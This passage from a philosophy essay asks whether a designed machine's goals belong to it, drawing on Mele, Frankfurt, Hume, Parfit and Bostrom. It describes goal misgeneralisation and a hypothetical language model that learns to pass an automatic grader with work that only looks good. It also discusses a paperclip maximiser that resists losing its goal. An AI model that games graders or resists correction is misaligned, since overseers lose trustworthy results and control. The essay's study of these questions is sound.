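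Popa's chief concern is responsibility. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine learns for itself, there may be nobody responsible for the harm it does. Suppose a Mars rover teaches itself new ways to explore and falls into a hole. Popa replies that this gap in responsibility appears only if we forget that the rover was designed to explore. Its designers should therefore improve it, perhaps by adding sensors. If a toy robot learns to race around a flat and injures a child, it may have been pursuing its goal of entertaining the child, but it broke a safety norm that its designers should have taken into account.

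This is a sensible account of who should be held responsible for the machine, but it doesn't show whose goal the machine was pursuing. If a dog bites a visitor, the owner is responsible, but it was the dog that wanted to bite. Popa's comparison with animals is also uneven. A hawk diving at a vole is trying to catch the vole, and we need to mention reproduction only to explain why hawks hunt. If a goal belonged to whatever explains its existence, human goals would belong to natural selection, as Dennett's argument about the robot and its sleeper threatened to imply.

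The paperclip machine is an even harder case for Popa. If a programming error produced the goal, nobody on the team ever wanted the earth turned into paperclips, so the goal is either the machine's or nobody's.

Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, examines a related argument, that a machine has only derived agency. On this view, the design ties everything a robot does to its designer's intentions, so the robot's actions are really the designer's, even when they surprise her. Berkich concentrates on a version that Lynne Rudder Baker published in 1981:

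1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. To form an intention is to think, with approval, "I shall do this", which takes a first-person perspective.
3. A machine only applies rules to the information it receives, and no amount of information about someone, described from the outside, adds up to the thought "that is me".
4. So machines can't act.

Oedipus illustrates the third step. He demanded that someone find the killer of Laius, not realising that he was the killer. More facts about the killer would have helped him only once he saw that they were about himself.

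Berkich has two replies. The first is that people rarely have such thoughts when they act. A caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the tiger" before climbing might be caught first. On Davidson's account, a person acts intentionally if a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it cause the action in the right way. Baker herself later allowed that dogs and infants have a simpler first-person perspective. A dog that digs up its bone reasons from its own point of view, without any concept of itself.

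The second reply is that Baker's picture of programming is too narrow. Berkich compares it to a toy car that steers by a notched plastic disc, so whoever cuts the notches decides the route. But machines can also sense obstacles, learn by trial and error, and run programs that evolved or were written by other programs. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity mapped the ground in front of them and chose their own routes.

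This second reply is more convincing about plans than about final goals. The rovers chose their routes, but mission control chose the destination. Similarly, the paperclip machine might learn everything it knows about wire by itself and still have been given its goal of making paperclips by a programmer. So we need to know whether a goal can be an agent's own if someone else put it there.

### A man made to order

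In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Alfred Mele imagined a man, Ernie, who owes everything about himself to a designer, the goddess Diana. She lives in a deterministic universe, where the laws of nature and the state of things at any one time settle everything that happens later. She wants a certain event to occur in thirty years, so she works out which zygote, placed in a woman called Mary, would grow into a man who would bring it about, and she assembles that zygote atom by atom. Ernie grows up knowing nothing about this. Thirty years later he thinks carefully about what to do, decides that a certain action is best, and does it, just as Diana planned.

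Mele uses the case to set out an argument that the way Diana made Ernie keeps him from being free or responsible, and that anyone else in a deterministic universe is in the same position, since earlier events settled their actions just as completely. Mele doesn't endorse the conclusion, but he thinks that people who believe free will is compatible with determinism need an answer to it.

The case also bears on whether a designed goal is the agent's own. Suppose Diana created Ernie's zygote so that he would donate a kidney to a stranger, and she wanted this only to keep a particular surgeon busy that afternoon. Ernie's goal is to save the stranger's life. Diana's goal is different, though it explains why he has his. Now imagine that an identical zygote had formed by chance and grown into a man with the same life and the same thoughts. It would be strange to say that this man's concern for the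 stranger was his own and that Ernie's wasn't.

Harry Frankfurt would say that Ernie's concern is his own because Ernie identifies with it. On Frankfurt's view, whether a desire is a person's own depends on how his desires fit together now. However an addict acquired his craving, he is in some sense its victim if he hates it, but he has made it his own if he is glad to have it.

Other philosophers think history matters, and an earlier example of Mele's shows why. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard, and her colleague Beth is just as talented but more easygoing. Their dean wants more publications, so he has brainwashers give Beth values like Ann's overnight. In the morning, Beth endorses her new values as wholeheartedly as Ann endorses hers. Most people would still say that Beth's new values aren't yet her own in the way Ann's are. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to assess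 her values and change them.

That is a good objection to Frankfurt, but it doesn't apply to Ernie. Diana didn't override anything he already valued, because he didn't exist until she made him. Engineers who build a machine with a goal are in Diana's position. If they took an agent that already had projects and records of its own and rewrote its goal overnight, they would be more like the dean. So even if history matters, it gives us no general reason to say that designed goals belong to the designer, only a reason to say this about some later changes.

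The paperclip machine does less well by Frankfurt's test than one might expect, because it never considers whether paperclips are worth wanting. It resists losing its goal, which looks like endorsement, but it would resist just as hard if its goal were to make staples. Its goal is its own only in the way that a dog's wish to bite is the dog's own. Bostrom notes that an agent could also have goals about its own goals, such as a wish to become more compassionate. Such a machine could examine one of its desires and reject it, as people sometimes do, whoever gave it the desire.

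### Goals that nobody chose

Engineers often don't get the goal they had in mind. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues described an agent trained on a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before. In this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralisation, the agent learns to pursue something that went along with the intended goal during training, much as people evolved a taste for sweetness because sweet things were usually nourishing.

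Something similar could happen in a far more capable system. Suppose developers train a language model by rewarding it whenever an automatic grader passes its work. The grader passes good work, but also some work that only looks good. The model might learn to do its tasks well, or it might learn to do whatever passes, and it could be hard to tell which during training. If it had learned to do whatever passes, it would produce work that only looked good whenever that was easier, even though the developers wanted it to do its tasks well.

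Popa would call both cases failures of design, and that seems right. But they are failures only because the system pursued something other than what its designers wanted, so the system's goal can't simply be the designers' goal. This doesn't make an accidental goal any more the system's own than an intended one would have been, just as a phobia a man picks up by accident is no more his own than the honesty his parents meant to teach him.

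In the constitution that it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, Anthropic says it hopes that a model's choices can be its own even though training shaped its character, and points out that everyone's character comes from somewhere. This kind of freedom consists in acting from coherent attitudes that the model endorses, which is close to Frankfurt's view. Anthropic also says that training on the document influences whether Claude agrees with it, so it doesn't treat Claude's agreement as strong evidence that the document is right.

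These two positions are compatible. Ernie's endorsement can make his values his own even if Diana arranged it, but an endorsement she arranged can't show that the values are good. Anthropic's first point is a hope, though, and someone impressed by Beth's case will want to know whether training gives a model any real chance to reject what it learns.

The constitution also asks Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight for now, partly because training may have left Claude with mistaken values that it can't detect. Bostrom's machine could never see the sense in this request, because although it can find out that it was wrong about how to make paperclips, nothing it cares about could show that making them was a mistake.

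### Whether anything justifies the goal

David Hume thought that nobody's ultimate ends could be mistaken in that way. In his view, we can use reason to work out how to get what we want, but not to decide what to want in the first place. In 1739 he wrote that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. By that standard, a machine that destroys the world for paperclips hasn't reasoned badly. But people can't justify their ultimate ends by reason either. A father can explain that he is working late to pay for his daughter's piano lessons, and that the lessons make her happy. If someone asks why her happiness matters, he has no further reason to give, just as the machine has none for making paperclips.

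Hume also held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom uses this to support the orthogonality thesis, because if Hume was right, no discovery about what is good could by itself give the machine a new motive. He adds that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. The machine's desire for paperclips might outweigh any motive that came from its beliefs, or a mind could be extremely intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that would motivate it.

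Derek Parfit, a realist, thought that some preferences are irrational however well someone acts on them. He imagined a man who cares normally about his future pains, except those that fall on a Tuesday. When planning ahead, this man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Bostrom takes no side on whether the man is irrational, because the man could still be an excellent planner. So planning well is no evidence that an end is worth pursuing, whether the planner is a machine or a person.

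If Parfit is right, the father has a justified end and the machine doesn't. Kantians reach a similar verdict for different reasons. Kant held that beings who can choose their own ends matter in themselves, so nobody may treat them as mere material. Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts for reasons has to value her own capacity to choose, and that consistency then requires her to value it in others. A machine that used people as raw material would violate this principle, if the principle applied to it. Like other norms that are supposed to come from agency itself, whether it applied would depend on whether the machine could ask for reasons as well as plan. If the machine couldn't, its actions would still be catastrophic for everyone else, but it wouldn't be ignoring a reason it had.

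A machine's goal might have a more modest justification in what the machine is for. Vaesen (2006), in *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, argues that there are real norms for artefacts. We expect a dropped pen to fall, but we wouldn't call it a bad pen if it somehow didn't, whereas we would if it didn't write. These norms aren't just predictions, because someone who has left his headlights on all night can say that his car ought to start while expecting that it won't. Nor are they always complaints about the manufacturer, since an old car ought to start even if its maker did everything right and its parts have worn out.

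Vaesen thinks such norms are conditional on a role. If a machine is to count as an adding machine, it ought to produce eleven when given seven and four. Realists such as Joseph Raz and Jonathan Dancy deny that artefacts have norms, because they think norms depend on reasons and only agents have reasons. For Dancy, "a knife ought to be sharp" isn't normative unless it favours some action, such as a manufacturer making sharper knives.

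Vaesen replies that realism doesn't explain human norms very well either. If reasons don't depend on human minds, people might never be able to recognise them. It is also unclear how a fact could "favour" an action, since favouring sounds like something a person does. Vaesen treats human norms as conditional too. If someone is to count as rational, she ought to act in a certain way given her beliefs and desires.

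This explains how artefacts can meet or miss standards of correctness, but it doesn't determine which role ought to matter. Bostrom's machine works perfectly as a paperclip maximiser, but it malfunctions disastrously as a product that a company ordered to keep its offices supplied with paperclips. Both judgements are correct, and neither gives the machine a reason to do anything. The same is true of people if their norms are conditional in this way, since a man can be an excellent burglar and a terrible neighbour.

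Whether a goal is justified doesn't depend on whether somebody designed it. Suppose engineers build a machine that looks after sick people and cares whether they recover, while evolution on another planet produces creatures that live for paperclips. If Parfit or Kant is right, the machine has the better goal, even though it was designed. If Hume is right, neither goal has any ultimate justification, and neither do ours. Unlike most people, the paperclip machine can't ask whether its goal is worth having, but that is because Bostrom imagined it with a single goal and nothing to weigh it against. A creature that evolved that way would also be unable to ask.
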